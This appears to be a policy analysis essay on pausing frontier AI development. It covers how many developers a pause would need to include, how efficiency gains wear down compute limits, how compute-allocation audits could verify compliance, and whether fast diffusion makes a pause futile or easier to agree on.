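A pause has to include every developer that could reach the halted frontier before the pause ends. By public measurements, at least five developers were within six months of the frontier at the start of December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have recently been weeks apart, Moonshot was three months behind and Amazon just under six. Ten or more developers were probably within 12 months. Zhipu was six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October, and xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax are likely to be in this group too, though no single index ranks them all. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have had to include far fewer companies, since it took about 14 months for an open-weight model to match GPT-4.

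Ten companies are too many for an informal understanding, but nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so two governments could cover most of them. This suits the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose better than a voluntary standard among laboratories.

The list may also be longer than necessary, because a developer's lag doesn't determine how long it would take to catch up with a halted leader. Suppose two followers in the earlier catch-up model are both seven months behind. One that can do research at half the leader's pace on its own would catch up after 9.7 months, while one that can manage only a fifth of that pace would need 14 months. A one-year pause would have to include the first but could leave out the second. Fast diffusion puts more developers close to the frontier, but some of them stay close only because the leaders keep making advances that spread to them.

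### How quickly a limit on compute wears out

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, then after t years a developer can match a run of 10^26 operations with only 10^26 ÷ a^t operations. The table shows the result after two years for the range of published estimates of a, and for a slower rate that might apply if most frontier research stopped. Its last column assumes, as before, that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

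| Annual gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed for a six-month run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 16,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10^25 | 7,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,800 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 440 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 60 |

At the sixfold rate, the cost of the run would fall from roughly $140 million to $4 million even if chips got no cheaper. Hundreds of companies and universities could then afford it, so more participants would have to be included as the limit lost its effect. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute thresholds only to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and setting up a way to update them. To keep up with sixfold gains, regulators would have to divide the limit by six every year.

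Efficiency probably would not keep improving this fast under a pause. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains they could reconstruct came from two changes that become more valuable as developers add compute. If nobody were allowed to use more compute, those gains would stop growing. Companies would also lose the large experiments that show which small-scale ideas are worth pursuing.

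Followers would still make progress during a pause, because they could adopt methods the leaders had already found and train on the outputs of existing models. The 16-fold rate comes from developers catching up in this way. A compute limit would therefore soon stop preventing developers from matching the best models that existed when the pause began, though it would keep them from surpassing those models for much longer. A pause meant to keep dangerous skills such as hacking from spreading widely would fail sooner than one meant to prevent superintelligence.

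Automated research could speed up efficiency gains under an agreement that limits only training runs, because companies would have spare chips and could use them to run thousands of AI agents on small experiments. Scher and colleagues propose banning dangerous research as well as large training runs. Without the research ban, efficiency gains could soon undermine their limit on training, which allows runs of just under 10^24 operations. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of that size would match one of today's 10^26 runs after about four years. If it grew sixfold every year, that would take about two and a half years. They acknowledge that advances in AI methods could make the agreement less effective.

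### What inspectors can see

A large training run is hard to hide. Sixteen thousand H100s draw roughly 20 megawatts with their servers and cooling, so they need a data centre, a substantial power connection and a supplier, who will have a record of the order. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, about 440 H100s would be enough to get the same result after two years, and they would fit in an ordinary office building. The efficiency gains that weaken a limit on compute therefore also make violations harder to detect.

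Even strict monitoring of large training runs misses other ways to improve models. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulation built around ever larger pretraining runs would weaken as companies turned to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. New ideas are even harder to detect, since a researcher can think of a method without a computer and test it on a few chips.

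Inspectors can examine how a company uses all its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on research depends on such inspection, including rules that don't mention computing power. For example, a company that promised to wait 90 days before using a new model for research could break that promise on chips nobody was monitoring.

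In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how an audit would work. The company records every job, including the chip type, the hours used, the person or program responsible and the model involved. It then sorts the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety work and capability research. Independent auditors check the records, and the company publishes the totals.

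The basic version would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have too much to gain from cheating. With further safeguards, Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, a company with a 15 per cent cap could secretly use 21 per cent, or 40 per cent more than its allowance. The slowdown would be weaker than agreed but still considerable.

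Evaluators inside a company could notice things that don't appear in records, such as a team that has stopped discussing its work. Amodei points to a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. An agreement between rival countries would have to rely more on counting chips and inspecting data centres. Fast diffusion could help a little, because engineers who change jobs or talk to friends at other companies can spread news of a secret project as easily as its methods.

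### The case that fast diffusion makes a pause futile

If knowledge spreads quickly, many developers are near the frontier, the cost of joining them keeps falling, and a pause fails if even one of them refuses to take part. On this view, the members of an agreement would give up their lead, and somebody else would build the same systems slightly later, perhaps with less care.

How much later depends on whether the developer outside the agreement can progress on its own. Suppose everyone else stops for two years, and the outsider starts seven months behind a leader that was gaining a point a month.

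| Outsider's own research, points per month | Share of the gap it closes each month by learning | Months to reach the halted frontier | Delay to the frontier after two years, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1/14 | 9.7 | 17 |
| 0.5, rising to 1 when the pause begins | 1/14 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

In the second row, the outsider keeps up mainly because of diffusion, so the pause achieves most of its purpose even if the outsider doesn't join. The AI Futures Project uses this reasoning to argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. People who think Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation should therefore expect a purely American slowdown to work fairly well. People who think Chinese developers are independent have more reason to call it futile.

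The third row is more worrying. The outsider uses models that are already available to double the speed of its own research, and two-thirds of the benefit disappears. In this case, diffusion before the pause has given the outsider enough to continue without further diffusion. During the pause, the members could restrict sales of chips and their best models, but they could not recall open-weight models. Those models will be more capable the later an agreement starts.

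A pause can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. Larsen and colleagues argue this about overhangs, and the argument also applies to outsiders taking the lead. A delay does harm overall only if the danger that follows outweighs the benefit of the time gained. Seven months of safety research on models that are already strong could be valuable if the outsider that then takes the lead uses the results.

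### The case that it makes agreement easier

Fast diffusion also reduces what companies and countries give up by agreeing to stop. A company that expects rivals to match it within months gives up only a short lead by stopping, and a country in that position has less reason to fear that stopping will leave it permanently behind. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

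Faster spread can also reduce the reward for cheating. Suppose a member of an agreement secretly keeps advancing by one point a month for three months before inspectors catch it, and everyone then resumes at the same pace. In the catch-up model's starting case, the others learn enough to halve the cheater's 3-point lead every five and a half months. If they learn twice as fast, the lead halves in under three months.

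Fast diffusion discourages cheating on a pause only if the cheat's gains spread to others. A company that keeps its new model for its own researchers shares very little, and if the model triples the speed of its research, three secret months bring 9 points instead of 3. The speed at which released models have spread so far will not reassure people who expect such acceleration. Fast diffusion makes small violations less rewarding, but inspectors would still have to find the large ones.

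When companies are only weeks apart, one month of cheating on an agreement is enough to change who leads. These companies would gain the most from an agreement, because none of them can slow down alone without being overtaken, but they would also need the quickest warning if one of them broke it. The American companies at least share a government that could send evaluators to all of them.

The United States and China are further apart, so the form of the limit matters more to them. If both froze development on the same day, American developers would keep a lead of several months. Under a common ceiling such as Pachocki's, the leader would reach the limit first and wait while others caught up. In the catch-up model's starting position, the follower would reach the ceiling five and a half months later. If the safety milestone took a year, the two would be level when the ceiling rose.

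The Chinese government would presumably prefer the ceiling, whereas Amodei wants pacing that does not sacrifice the American lead. The faster gains spread, the shorter that lead is and the less the two sides have to disagree about. But lifting a ceiling all at once would leave several equal rivals free to race, each with a year of unused research, which is close to the most dangerous starting position in the race models. Pachocki's idea of successive limits would help if developers agreed on the second limit before they lifted the first.
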